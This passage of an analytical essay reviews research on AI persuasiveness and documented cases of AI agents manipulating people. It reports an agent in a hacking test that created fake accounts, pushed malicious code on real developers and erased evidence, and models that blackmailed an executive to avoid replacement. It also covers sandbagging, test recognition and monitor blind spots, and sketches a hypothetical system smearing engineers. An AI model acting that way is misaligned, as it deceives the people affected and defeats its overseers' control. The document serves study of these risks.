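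Post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text, made a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would most change a person's mind, then used it to choose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn. With this method, a small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A safety policy that covered only the largest models would therefore miss some very persuasive ones.

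The researchers also told the models to use one of eight strategies. Giving people facts and evidence worked best, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Appealing to people's moral values, or asking about their experiences and listening without judgement, worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

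However, the models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. The researchers checked 466,769 claims with an AI fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals, and it rated 81% of the claims accurate overall. When the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model required to keep producing facts may use up the reliable ones and start offering weaker ones.

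The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They also estimated that a system combining the best model, training and prompt would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed to begin with. It would get 30% of its claims wrong.

If this applies to the freight system, the system could do well by sending every legislator the same long list of claims about hospital supplies, most of them true. It wouldn't need a psychological profile of each legislator.

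### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

These experiments did not show whether AI could beat skilled persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this by analysing 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants exchanged messages with a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. In three of the four experiments, the partner argued for one of ten positions on British policy.

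The human persuaders had strong financial incentives to do well. The best four in each expert group won between £250 and £1,000, and the debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they did compared with AI. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten positions themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. Another group was made up of the top performers in a tournament where 1,154 ordinary people competed to change strangers' minds.

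| Human persuaders | Average change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI was more persuasive than every human group. It changed the minds of 48% of the people who had opposed the position it argued for, compared with 24–34% for the human groups. If those rates applied to twelve legislators who all wanted to shut down the freight system, the system would persuade about six of them, and a human expert would persuade three or four. Legislators would probably be harder to persuade than paid volunteers, since AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew the issue well.

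The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with it, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what it would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims. Their results improved only slightly, and the improvement could have been due to chance.

A fourth experiment measured how much people gave to charity after a conversation. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to one of 18 canvassers, from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, gave 6.6 pence more on average than a control group. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more, over three times the increase. Giving away part of a small bonus matters much less to people than changing their vote or supporting a coup, so the experiment is weak evidence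 about decisions like those.

### Why AI won

The AI normally replied in less than a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI wait about 92 seconds and write only about 55 words, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

At full speed, the AI also kept people talking for more turns than the coached debaters did, so it gave each person nearly seven times as much text. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when it was slowed down. Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between the AI and human persuaders.

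This suggests that the AI won by supplying more information in the time available, and that its individual arguments were no better than a good debater's. The researchers limited speed and length together, so we can't tell which mattered more. They also stopped everyone from pasting text, which kept the debaters from using AI but also from using prepared arguments. A human team with a collection of prepared answers might have done better.

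If AI persuades mainly by supplying information, its advantage should depend on the format. In a parliamentary hearing where each witness speaks for five minutes, the freight system could say little more than the engineers. In private messages with a legislator, it could answer every objection immediately and in detail. It would have good reason to prefer private messages, because its opponents could not reply to them.

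The tie is only partly reassuring, because the slowed AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. In practice, few people would force it to write slowly.

### Persuading people of false things

An AI that gives people more information could leave them better informed. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI can also mislead people. Participants took a quiz of two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. They chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The human persuaders earned money when quiz takers followed their advice.

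People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. This fell to 62% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55%, not much better than guessing, when Claude did. When the persuader argued for the right answer, it rose to 78% with a human and 82% with Claude. So Claude was better than people at both helping and misleading quiz takers, and its lead was larger when misleading them.

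On the first question of the quiz, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human persuader's, but the gap narrowed by about one point with each further question. After people caught Claude arguing for an answer they were sure was wrong, they followed its advice 61% of the time instead of 73%. Catching a human persuader made no such difference. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 was no more persuasive than humans overall but was still better at misleading people.

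Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude persuaded people partly by sounding certain, because it used more words like "completely" and "totally". But in the 2026 experiments, AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders and was still more persuasive, so certainty is probably not the main explanation.

Conspiracy theories are harder to check than quiz answers, which people can often remember or work out. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, with the model arguing either for or against it. The models substantially changed people's beliefs in both directions, and people rated the AI as more informative when it promoted the theory.

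These effects were easy to reduce. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and correcting the false claims afterwards reversed the effect. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. But all three remedies depend on someone other than the persuader. A misaligned AI would have no reason to instruct itself to be accurate, and it might be the only one able to correct the false claims.

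People are poor at spotting false claims made by AI systems. In the 2026 experiments, whether people thought their AI partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. Audiences can do little to enforce accuracy, and Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that it will depend mostly on those who build and run the systems.

### Why so little of this shows up in public life

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found hardly any sign that AI had swayed voters in the American midterm elections of November 2026, though we might expect some if AI can out-argue champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost badly. If the advertisements had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls had underestimated Democrats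 by about four points.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because advertisements are one-way messages, which are less persuasive than conversations, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Tadepalli's example of campaign chatbots is more relevant because it involves conversation. One campaign used AI to text voters, and 1.7% of them replied. Of those, 10–20% kept talking for an hour or more. At those rates, texting a million people would lead to between 1,700 and 3,400 conversations of that length.

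In experiments, researchers pay participants for their attention. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting attention is the hard part and persuading people is comparatively easy. Simon cites an estimate that AI could win over a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. That would cut a campaign's cost per voter by between a quarter and a half, which is useful but would not transform politics.

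The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. By then, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

Fading matters less if people talk to the AI again. Suppose each conversation adds 12 points, people have one a month, and 40% of the total effect survives until the next. The effect would level off at 20 points (12 ÷ 0.6). Nobody has tested this, and the real figure could be much lower, because the AI would run out of new arguments and people might grow wary, as the quiz takers did. It could also be higher if people came to trust the AI.

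*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an October 2026 essay by Linch, tries to weigh the experimental results against the lack of similar effects in the real world. Using a broad definition of persuasion, Linch placed current systems between an average person and an average professional. By December, Linch was rating the two settings separately, with AI's lab performance between that of professionals and the best humans, and its real-world performance between that of average people and professionals.

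One of Linch's reasons is that industries that depend on persuasion have adopted AI at about the same rate as other office work. Programmers adopted it much faster once it could do a large part of their job. If AI were already better than most salespeople at selling, companies would probably have noticed. The argument is reasonable, but companies can be slow to change, and a customer who would read 300 words from a chatbot might still want to meet a person before signing a large contract.

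Getting people's attention may be much easier for a misaligned AI than for a political campaign. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and they start the conversations themselves. The freight system doesn't need a legislator to open a text from a stranger if it already writes the legislator's briefings. The poor results of campaign chatbots show how hard it is for an AI to reach people who have no reason to listen to it, but they are much weaker evidence about an AI that people consult every day.

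### Influence operations

Governments and their contractors have more experience of reaching people who haven't sought them out. They have also been using AI for several years, with mixed results. In 2024 OpenAI described five covert operations that had used its models. Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Some operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

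AI has helped propagandists more with quantity than with persuasiveness. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda site with links to Russia before and after it began using AI. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, they examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that the site doubled its output while its articles remained as persuasive as before.

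The best measurement of such campaigns' effects is of Storm-1516, a Russian operation that invents stories and pays influencers to spread them. *State-sponsored agenda setting*, a 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, tracked false stories about Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy and his wife. One false story was that she had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody had mentioned Cartier in posts about Zelenskyy before, so the researchers could track the story by counting posts on X that contained both names.

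The researchers tracked 11 stories on X. In the week after a story appeared, an average of 7.5% of all posts about Zelenskyy contained its keywords, up from almost none. A week later the share had fallen to 1%. Posts linking Zelenskyy with corruption of any kind rose from 10% of the discussion to about 17%. The researchers also tracked Google searches related to the stories, which show that people were curious enough to look something up.

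The study measured attention, not belief. Someone who posts about the jewellery may be mocking the story, and someone who searches for it may be checking whether it is true. But two of the researchers, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, think the campaign's aim is to get attention. Linvill explains in Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that changing what people talk about can be as powerful as changing their minds, because politicians may take the conversation for public opinion.

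The freight system could use the same method against the engineers. If it spread a story that one of them had bought a yacht with money from a rival company, many people might not believe it, but they would still spend a week arguing about it and have less time to examine the logs.

It is unclear how much AI helps Storm-1516. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports Ukrainian intelligence's claim that Russian military intelligence paid for the group's AI tools. It also reports that the group produced stories in early 2026 at twice the rate of a year earlier. But people run the campaign, and the influencers' existing audiences may matter more than how the group writes its stories. The study therefore shows that an operation can change public discussion without persuading many people, but not that an AI could do this alone.

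Propagandists can also reach people through chatbots that those people already trust. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that mainstream news had barely covered, so the models had to rely on whatever websites they could find. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that both models repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers to questions about such claims. The researchers chose topics where the models were likely to fail, so the figure for ordinary questions would be much lower. Still, a propagandist who publishes on a topic with little news coverage no longer has to attract readers to the site, because a chatbot may repeat its claims to them.

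The lack of visible success should make us only somewhat less worried about influence operations. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, points out that researchers have less and less access to data from social media platforms, which makes such operations harder to check. The US government has also dismantled much of its capacity to monitor them. Researchers know only about the operations that someone has caught, and a skilled AI would try to avoid being caught.

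### Could persuasion become superhuman?

Some people doubt that anything could be much more persuasive than the best humans. If extraordinary political talent existed, they argue, we would see some people use it to win power repeatedly in very different circumstances. But most famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, and they may simply have been the right person at the right time. Even hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to work.

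The usual counterexample is a religious founder such as Muhammad, a former merchant who ruled most of Arabia by the time he died. But he is only one case, and he too may have benefited from good timing.

The 2026 experiments give better evidence, and some of it supports the sceptics. Human persuaders within each group typically differed in skill by less than one point, and the highest estimate for any of the 275 people was 9.9 points. But AI averaged about 14 points, so the absence of extraordinary human persuaders is weak evidence of a limit on persuasion in general. People may be similarly persuasive because they all type and remember at roughly the same speed.

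The second argument comes from evolution. For hundreds of thousands of years, people who could win allies and talk their way out of trouble had more children, while skill at algebra gave no such advantage. Human brains may therefore be much closer to the limit of possible ability in persuasion than in mathematics, so AI should take longer to overtake people at persuasion.

This could well explain why AI proved famous theorems before it won any elections. But evolution also improved people's resistance to persuasion, so human persuaders may be only about as good as their audiences' defences allow. Those defences developed against other people. If a stranger writes you 600 thoughtful words, you can infer that they took some trouble over you. An AI can write that much to everyone, and readers may assume it took the same trouble. Participants in the fundraising experiment rated the AI as more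 empathetic than the professional canvassers.

An AI system could talk to a million people separately and remember every conversation, which no human can do. Those abilities could matter even if its arguments were no better than a good debater's.

A third objection is that people who don't want to change their minds usually don't. The experiments partly confirm this, since more than half of the people who initially opposed the AI's position still didn't support it afterwards. Someone with a salary, a reputation or a religion at stake would presumably be harder to persuade than a volunteer discussing transport policy.

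Linch can accept much of this, because Linch's definition of superhuman persuasion doesn't require hypnosis or irresistible arguments. An AI would qualify if it was clearly better than the best politicians at building coalitions, even if most voters never changed their minds about anything. It could find people who already agreed with it and offer the others something they wanted. The sceptics give strong reasons to doubt that an AI could persuade any person of any claim, but much weaker reasons to doubt that one could win slightly more often than any human has.

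### How developers treat the risk

AI companies have disagreed about whether to treat persuasion as a potentially catastrophic risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for. The first version, published in December 2023, listed persuasion alongside hacking and weapons, and OpenAI used it to rate GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list and said it would instead address the problem through its usage rules, which banned political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse.

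Google DeepMind, by contrast, added "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It set a threshold for models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm.

OpenAI's revised list was meant for harms that are severe and either sudden or impossible to undo. A single misleading conversation does not meet that standard, and its effect mostly fades within months. But a long campaign could do lasting damage if it changed who controlled a government or an AI company. Usage rules can stop customers from running such a campaign, but they would do little against a misaligned model running one for itself.

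Either approach depends on good tests, and the results vary greatly with how the tests are done. OpenAI had paid raters compare written arguments by GPT-4o with replies from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Linch recounts that GPT-4o did better than about 78% of the human replies. Researchers in Zurich later ran the same model on the forum itself without telling its users, and it did better than about 98% of them. The two tests used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. In the Zurich experiment, the AI also lied about who it was, posing as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor, which an ordinary laboratory test would not allow.

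Going by the *Science* experiments, a company that tested only single messages would miss about a third of its model's effect in conversation. A company that limited replies to human length in tests might conclude that its model was no more persuasive than a good debater. The limit could also be a safeguard, since a chatbot that kept its political answers short would probably change fewer minds. But people who wanted thorough answers would have a reason to switch to a competitor that offered them.

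## Whether present systems manipulate people unprompted

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told each model whom to persuade and of what. A misaligned AI would have to start persuading people without such instructions. An AI agent did this in July 2026 to finish a test. It invented several people and used them to press a stranger into accepting harmful code, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In Toronto, Christiano later cited the case.

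### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well new AI models can hack by having them break into small practice networks. A model succeeds if it retrieves a protected piece of data, called the flag. In late July, AISI ran one such challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the models internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure their full ability.

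According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. By OpenAI's account, Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public view, and used outside internet services to look for a way into the practice network. This broke the rules of the test, but it wasn't manipulation. The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs, which is still compatible with their doing so in up to about 7% of runs on average.

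Most of Mythos 5's actions came from one agent. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that this agent had failed to get the flag by the permitted routes. It then noticed that a machine in the practice network was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers publish and discuss code. The agent looked for a project that the machine might download software from, and chose one whose developers had nothing to do with the test. If the agent could get harmful code into that project, the machine might install it.

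Open-source projects have maintainers, who review proposed changes and decide whether to accept them. The agent researched this project's maintainers, proposed a change containing harmful code, and created several fake accounts to urge a maintainer to approve it. The Record reports that the agent timed the fake endorsements to look independent. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run harmful code.

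When people questioned the change in public, the agent argued back, telling a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." It removed evidence, claimed there had been an accident, and edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also considered returning under a new name.

The attempt failed because a maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI's security team found out separately, because the agent had used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of harm, but said that in several cases the agent had come close to succeeding, and that its failure had depended on people being careful.

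The fake endorsements are a small example of shaping. They gave the maintainer a false impression of what other programmers thought, much as the freight system could use sock puppets to make shutdown look like a fringe cause. The agent also edited its posts, which changed the evidence other readers would use to judge the argument.

The nine runs out of 43 may overstate how often Mythos 5 would begin such an attack by itself. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these, so the runs were not independent.

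AISI's choices also contributed. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route, which made the challenge very hard or impossible to solve within the rules. But other agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed. AISI had not told any of the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such a warning.

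### Whether Mythos 5 believed the people were real

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the test's designers had invented them. If it sincerely believed this, it thought it was deceiving fictional characters, and the incident would be weaker evidence about how it treats people. AISI and Anthropic each investigated and published their results on 23 October. Anthropic did not treat the belief as an excuse. It called the episode "a serious failure of alignment" and, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), described the use of fake identities as "a severe form of dishonesty".

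The model had poor reasons for its belief. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But human programmers who use such assistants keep the same file in their projects, so the file was not evidence either way.

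All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If Mythos 5 had only been confused, we would expect some of its mistakes to point the other way. It also made more such mistakes than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. As it got further into the task, it became more likely to call the maintainer simulated, although the evidence for this had not grown stronger. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model favoured conclusions that would let it carry on. Its belief was also inconsistent. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the model called GitHub "genuinely real".

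The researchers then tested whether Mythos 5 would stop the attack if it had better evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Agents on long tasks regularly replace the record of their work with a summary and continue from that. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before it submitted the harmful code and added such evidence to it. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet, or asked it about the maintainer and the rules.

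After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every run, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

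The models may not have thought about harm until someone asked. Depending on the model, it reasoned explicitly about harm to real people or systems in only 11–57% of the runs where it attacked. Failing to consider a victim is different from recognising the harm and going ahead, although the victim is harmed either way. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the models' training in good behaviour carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, a parliamentary committee could ask the freight system whether it would be wrong to deceive legislators, get a good answer, and learn very little about how it behaves when it writes their briefings.

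Anthropic investigated and agreed that Mythos 5 had kept attacking after it was clear that its targets were real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which the company had already found biased reasoning. In those tests, Claude models broke into real systems after the evaluators had wrongly told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Those models had much better reason to think their targets were simulated than Mythos 5 did in AISI's test, where the internet access was deliberate.

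Both investigations found that newer Anthropic models attacked much less often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the investigators disagree about whether the cause is better training or a better ability to recognise tests. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the drop to training, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment.

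### Simulations with other models

AISI also tested whether such attacks were unique to Mythos 5. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated hacking challenges for *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. Nearly all began with a summary of many failed attempts, and another AI simulated the internet, including any people the agent contacted. AISI reported results for three OpenAI models in September, including the new GPT-6 Astra, and for eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic in October. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to get harmful code into a project outside the test.

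| Model | September | October | Main reason it gave when it did not attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Not reported | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29% | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Not reported | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Not reported | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Not reported | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
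| Opus 5.5 | Not reported | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had an attack rate of zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or against the rules, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. If GPT-5.5 had been better at getting past GitHub's sign-up checks, it might have attacked too. This may partly explain why attack rates rose from each OpenAI model to the next.

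These figures don't measure how often the agents manipulated people, because some agents tried to deliver harmful code without first trying to influence a human reviewer, and others created fake identities but ran out of time to use them. Astra's use of its fake identities is more relevant to human discourse. It sometimes made useful contributions to a project before submitting a harmful one. It also used fake accounts to dispute security reviews that had correctly identified the danger. The freight system would be doing the same thing if it used sock puppets to discredit the engineers' logs.

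Clearer instructions greatly reduced misbehaviour. In the ten scenarios where it had been most common in early tests, Astra tried to deliver harmful code in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49.

Astra also often asked for permission, which the other two OpenAI models never did. In the same ten scenarios, it asked about a specific action in 82% of runs. Each time it got the same automatic reply, which told it to proceed to the next step using its best judgement. It treated this as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. Asking permission is a good habit, but it doesn't restrain a system that treats any reply as approval.

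The rates vary greatly with the test. AISI found that Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver harmful code in 0.3% of runs. In separate simulations by Anthropic, the same model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for its predecessor, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The two sets of tests used different scenarios and measured different things. Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5 in both, but neither result shows how often it would manipulate someone in ordinary use.

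### Blackmail and a public attack

In 2025 Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of email at fictional firms. In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive called off the replacement. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs, and models from Google, OpenAI and xAI did so in most of theirs.

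The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and had put the secret in its inbox. The experiment therefore shows that models would use blackmail in an extreme case, but gives little evidence of how often such cases arise. Those models are now old, but in the summer of 2026 Anthropic ran new simulations to look for serious misbehaviour in models from six companies, and still found some.

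The same follow-up mentions a real-world case from early 2026. An AI agent working under the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. A volunteer maintainer rejected it, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The agent's operator does not appear to have asked for the post, and later apologised and took it down.

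This case is closer to public debate than the fake accounts were, because the agent tried to use other people's opinion of the maintainer to pressure him, rather than just sending him a threat. Test awareness is also a much less likely explanation, since the agent was dealing with a real project on its operator's behalf. But this is a single case, and an operator's general instructions can make an agent more combative than its developer intended. The attack was also not subtle, since the agent signed it with its own name and it was easy to trace.

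### Withholding effort instead of persuading

An AI could also influence people by secretly doing a job badly. Suppose researchers ask a model to help test a new way of monitoring AI systems, and the model has doubts about the work. It could say no and explain why. If it instead made up an obstacle, it would mislead the researchers about what was possible, and they might drop a good idea.

Unlike Mythos 5, which deceived people with fake accounts to complete its task, this model would deceive people to avoid completing its task. An AI with doubts about a policy could distort public debate in the same way. If legislators asked the freight system to estimate the benefits of a shutdown, it might do a careless analysis, report that the data were inadequate, and influence the vote without making an argument.

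### From one maintainer to public debate

The incident supports one of the main claims in the case for shaping. Mythos 5's agents behaved much like Karnofsky's imaginary assistant that deceives a television seller. Their goal had nothing to do with a software maintainer, but one of them deceived a maintainer because he could help or stop it.

The simulations also bear on Thorstad's reply that an agent may value honesty too much to do everything that would be useful to it. Opus 5 had the same incentives as Mythos 5 but attacked in only 1% of runs, mostly because it judged attacks harmful or out of scope. If that judgement was sincere, training can produce restraint, but Mythos 5's behaviour shows that developers can't yet rely on training to do so.

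None of these cases shows a standing aim to manage public debate. The agent in July turned to the maintainer only after its other attempts had failed, and if it had got the flag, it would have had no further reason to influence him. Its fake accounts argued about one piece of code, and there is no sign that it was trying to change what people believed about AI, Anthropic or anything else. The blackmailing models tried to stop one executive's decision, and MJ Rathbun tried to reverse one maintainer's.

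However, an AI without a standing aim to manage public debate could still try to manage it if its task depended on that debate for long enough. Mythos 5's challenge in July depended on one maintainer, so it tried to influence that person. The freight system's job lasts for years and depends on legislators, newspapers and unions. If it acted the same way, it would try to influence all of them, and outsiders couldn't distinguish its behaviour from that of an AI with a standing aim.

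It is uncertain whether the behaviour would extend to campaigns lasting years, which take planning and coordination that no known case has involved. The attempts so far have been clumsy enough for volunteers to see through, and larger campaigns would give people more chances to notice. A model that behaves well when it has time to consider a political question might therefore never start one, even if it cheats on a hacking test. However, agents in both the AISI test and the Hugging Face attack found ways to work together without anyone arranging it.

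Almost all this evidence also comes from tests of hacking, which often involves deception. Human security testers, for example, sometimes send fake emails to a client's staff with the client's permission. A model trained on such work may have learned to treat tricking people as normal in that setting. Järviniemi and colleagues say their results don't show whether models behave the same way elsewhere.

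### Models that recognise a test

A test can make a model look worse or better than it is, depending on what the model suspects about the test. The model may do things to people it thinks are simulated that it wouldn't do to real people, or it may behave better than usual because it thinks someone is checking.

GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its October runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Astra's rate of 32% may therefore be too high. But Souly and colleagues found that its reasons for suspicion could be wrong. It once declared a string fake because it miscounted the required 64 characters as 63. It also attacked some targets that it had earlier described as probably real.

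Anthropic's newer models that misbehaved less were much more likely than Mythos 5 to consider that they might be in a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests and never attacks in those. If it attacks in a share m of all its tests, its rate when it doesn't recognise the test is

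u = m ÷ (1 − a).

Opus 5's measured rate was 1%. If it had recognised 90% of the tests and behaved well in those only because it recognised them, its rate in the others would have been 10%. A measured rate of zero can also mislead. If a model recognises 95% of 500 tests, only the other 25 show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. Even if it never attacks in those 25, its true rate in such situations could be as high as 11%.

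Nobody knows the right value of *a*, or whether recognising a test really changes what these models do. In the 2025 blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of runs where it said the situation was real and about 7% of runs where it said it was a test. The difference is large, but it doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour. A model that was about to blackmail someone might be more likely to describe the situation as real, or something else in its reasoning might explain both.

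Later models may recognise tests without saying so. Anthropic's researchers therefore examine the model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43% of the audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, they found signs that awareness of a test had influenced a choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, the 43% figure can't be used to correct any other result.

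Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says it thinks the test is simulated. Mythos 5 said the same when its targets were real. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested.

### What the record would miss

This record includes only what someone noticed. AISI detected the July incident because the agent used Tor, which set off an alarm. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. If the agent had reached GitHub less conspicuously, AISI might have learned about the fake accounts much later, from the maintainer, or not at all.

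Searches of old records can also miss things. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had got into real systems during hacking tests, and found three. It had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This is good evidence that such break-ins are rare. But the first stage of the search picked out transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and slightly slanted advice to a user would leave no such sign.

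Monitors that read a model's reasoning have a related weakness. If a model convinces itself that its actions are fine, its reasoning looks innocent, even if it isn't trying to evade the monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, for this reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of Anthropic's own incidents.

The public record also depends on what companies choose to publish. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of misbehaviour by AI agents, includes 24 cases from public documents. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI post. A company that published nothing would appear to have had no incidents. Many of the published descriptions are too short for outsiders to judge what happened.

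The record therefore contains more clumsy than skilful manipulation. Suppose one model manipulates people 10 times and they notice 90% of the time, while another does it 100 times and they notice 1% of the time. On average, the record would contain nine cases for the first model and one for the second, although the second manipulated people ten times as often. The known cases involve fake accounts with an obvious purpose, a signed attack on a named person and an explicit threat. A chatbot that left one good argument out of its answers to political questions would be far harder to catch, and so would a system that stayed quiet until it was in a stronger position.

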